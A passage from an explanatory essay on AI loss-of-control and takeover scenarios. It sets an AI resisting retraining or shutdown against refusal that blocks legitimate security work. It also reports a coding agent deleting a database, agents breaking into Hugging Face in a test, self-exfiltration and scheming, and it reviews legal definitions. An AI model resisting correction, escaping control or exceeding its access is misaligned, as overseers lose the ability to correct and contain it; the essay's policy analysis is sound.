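Case 4 becomes more likely even though the AI is half as likely to be misaligned, because the number of plots triples. The total chance of a takeover still falls from 43 to 32 per cent. In this example, one project is worse overall only if a human dictatorship is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an AI takeover. But if centralisation reduced the chance of misalignment only from 40 to 35 per cent, one project would be worse overall even if a dictatorship were only about three-quarters as bad as an AI takeover.

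Nobody knows the real numbers, so it makes sense to look for ways to get the benefits of centralisation with less risk. Forethought recommends that any central project answer to legislators and courts as well as the head of state, and that several organisations be able to sell access to its systems. Some risk would remain, because a leader who controlled the project might also control the people meant to supervise it.

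Forethought takes a similar approach to access. It would share strategic skill widely, give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee AI that can design weapons. It warns most strongly against giving only one party access to a dangerous ability. Giving nobody access is safe only if nobody can get around the restriction, because the first person to do so would be the only one with the ability.

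### Obedience and refusal

An AI that always obeys its user would not go beyond the crime in case 2 or betray the faction in case 4. But it would carry out the order to destroy humanity in case 1 and help the faction set up a dictatorship. An AI that refuses malicious users could prevent these harms, but it would have to judge for itself which users are malicious.

Some participants in the discussion with Davidson disagreed about how far an AI should act on its own judgement. One wanted AIs to have a sense of their purpose and resist anyone who tried to use them for another, so that companies would never need to produce an unrestricted model. Another worried that people would be unable to correct such an AI if its values turned out to be terrible, and that it might begin by taking over, since many people would always disagree with it. A third replied that teaching a model not to help build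 bombs already gives it some values. As models face more sophisticated attempts to manipulate them, this training has to shape their values more deeply, and mistakes in it become more dangerous.

One compromise is to build an AI that refuses harmful tasks but never resists when people shut it down or retrain it. This would protect against an ordinary criminal who uses a company's model. It wouldn't protect against anyone who can retrain the model, such as a company's executives or a person who has downloaded the weights, because they could remove the refusals. An AI that resisted retraining might stop them, but if its values were wrong, its resistance would also stop everyone else from correcting it.

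If the AI shouldn't resist, other people have to. A company could require several people to approve any retraining of a powerful model. That would make a plot inside the company harder, but it wouldn't help in cases 1 to 3 once the weights were public.

Refusal also gets in the way of legitimate work. People have to find a security hole before they can fix it, and researchers who study hidden loyalties may need to train a model that has one. Forethought suggests letting the AI help with such requests, keeping a record, and later checking whether the work matched the person's official duties. This might catch an employee who needed weeks of help, but in an army a single harmful answer could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

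### Categories in laws and company policies

Recent laws and policies often have a category for loss of control, but they differ on whether it covers deliberate release. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, includes three kinds of "catastrophic risk", each involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One is an AI giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction. Another is an AI carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The last is an AI "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

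The second category suits mixed cases well because, if the harm were large enough, it would cover both the killings in case 1 and the extortion in case 2, whether or not the agent was following orders. The third is harder to apply to case 1, because an agent that does what its user ordered has arguably not evaded that user's control. Case 4 might fall outside the second category while the faction supervised the AI, and enter the third when the AI discarded the faction. The law places its duties on developers, which must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, so it has no separate offence for the person who releases an agent.

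The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI). It defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. Case 1 fits this definition once nobody can recall the agent. But the causes the code lists, such as misalignment, deception and self-replication, all concern the AI. A company that worked only from this list could overlook the person who ordered the AI to escape.

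The code also requires developers to secure model weights against "unauthorised releases", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The requirement ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it doesn't apply to a model that is weaker than one already available for download. This exemption is reasonable, since guarding the weaker model would achieve little, but each new open-weight model therefore reduces the number of models that companies have to protect.

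US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2025 under which the Department of Energy would evaluate such risks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, quote the bill's definition of loss of control, which includes an AI that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators". In case 1 the agent may defy its designers while obeying its operator, which meets the definition because defying either is enough. The bill also has a weaponization category, but according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, it concerns foreign adversaries and foreign terrorist organizations, so it is not clear that a domestic cult would fall under it.

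Company policies use similar language. Stix and colleagues report that some companies have promised to test for abilities that could help an AI "undermine human control", a phrase from Google DeepMind's policy. These tests are also relevant to case 1 because they measure abilities rather than motives.

Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control. Under the EU's wording, the coding agent that deleted a company's database arguably counts, because its user couldn't reliably direct it. Under the *International AI Safety Report*'s wording it doesn't, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues propose grading events by severity and by how hard the harm is to stop. "Deviation" is easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but can be contained, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. An emergency planner could apply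 these grades to all four cases without knowing who was to blame. However, the only triggers Stix and colleagues consider are misalignment and other malfunctions, which leaves out a person who releases an AI deliberately.

### When it matters who is in charge

Ngo's claim holds up well for security. The EU code defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems", and its definition of stolen weights covers a model that copies itself as well as a person who takes it. A company can use the same safeguards to protect its weights against both. It should still account for their different abilities, since an AI can't carry a hard drive out of the building and an employee can't try thousands of passwords a second by hand.

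Investigators can also start detection before they know who is in charge. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which looks for signs of loss of control in publicly available information, describes an agent that gets free through "self-exfiltration, model theft, or scheming" and then gathers computing power, money and labour. An investigator would want to trace unexplained purchases of computing power in any of these cases. A company in the position of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into during a test, has to fix the vulnerability and cut off the intruder whether or not a person ordered the attack.

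Under the EU code, a developer has five days to report a serious security breach, including stolen weights, and ten to report a death. The first report must describe the harm and the chain of events as far as the developer knows them, but the root cause analysis can wait for the final report, due within 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident. This schedule suggests that how far the person and the model were each at fault becomes important by the final report, when it affects what to do next. Repairing the model may leave a criminal who gave the order free to try another one, and arresting the user won't fix the other copies if the model had goals of its own.

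When courts punish people, they have to consider who was in charge. A faction leader who planned a coup deserves a different sentence from an employee whom an AI tricked into renting a server, even if both helped the same AI. A court can also order that an AI be deleted, but this protects the public only if someone can find all the copies.

Deterrence depends on what the party in charge fears. A general may give up a plot to avoid prison, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a rogue AI would have different motives from a human enemy and might be impossible to deter or threaten. Threatening a general allied with the AI could still help if the AI needed the army. If the AI no longer needed the general, the threat would come too late, and a government that mistook the general for the party in charge might waste its only chance to act.

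Negotiators have even more reason to know who is in charge, because the members of a misaligned coalition want different things. An amnesty might persuade soldiers to desert, especially if they learned that the AI would probably discard them after victory. It would not persuade the AI, which might want computing power or a guarantee that nobody would delete it. Negotiators who treated the coalition as a single party could easily make an offer to someone unable to accept it and miss the chance to turn the human faction and the AI against each other.
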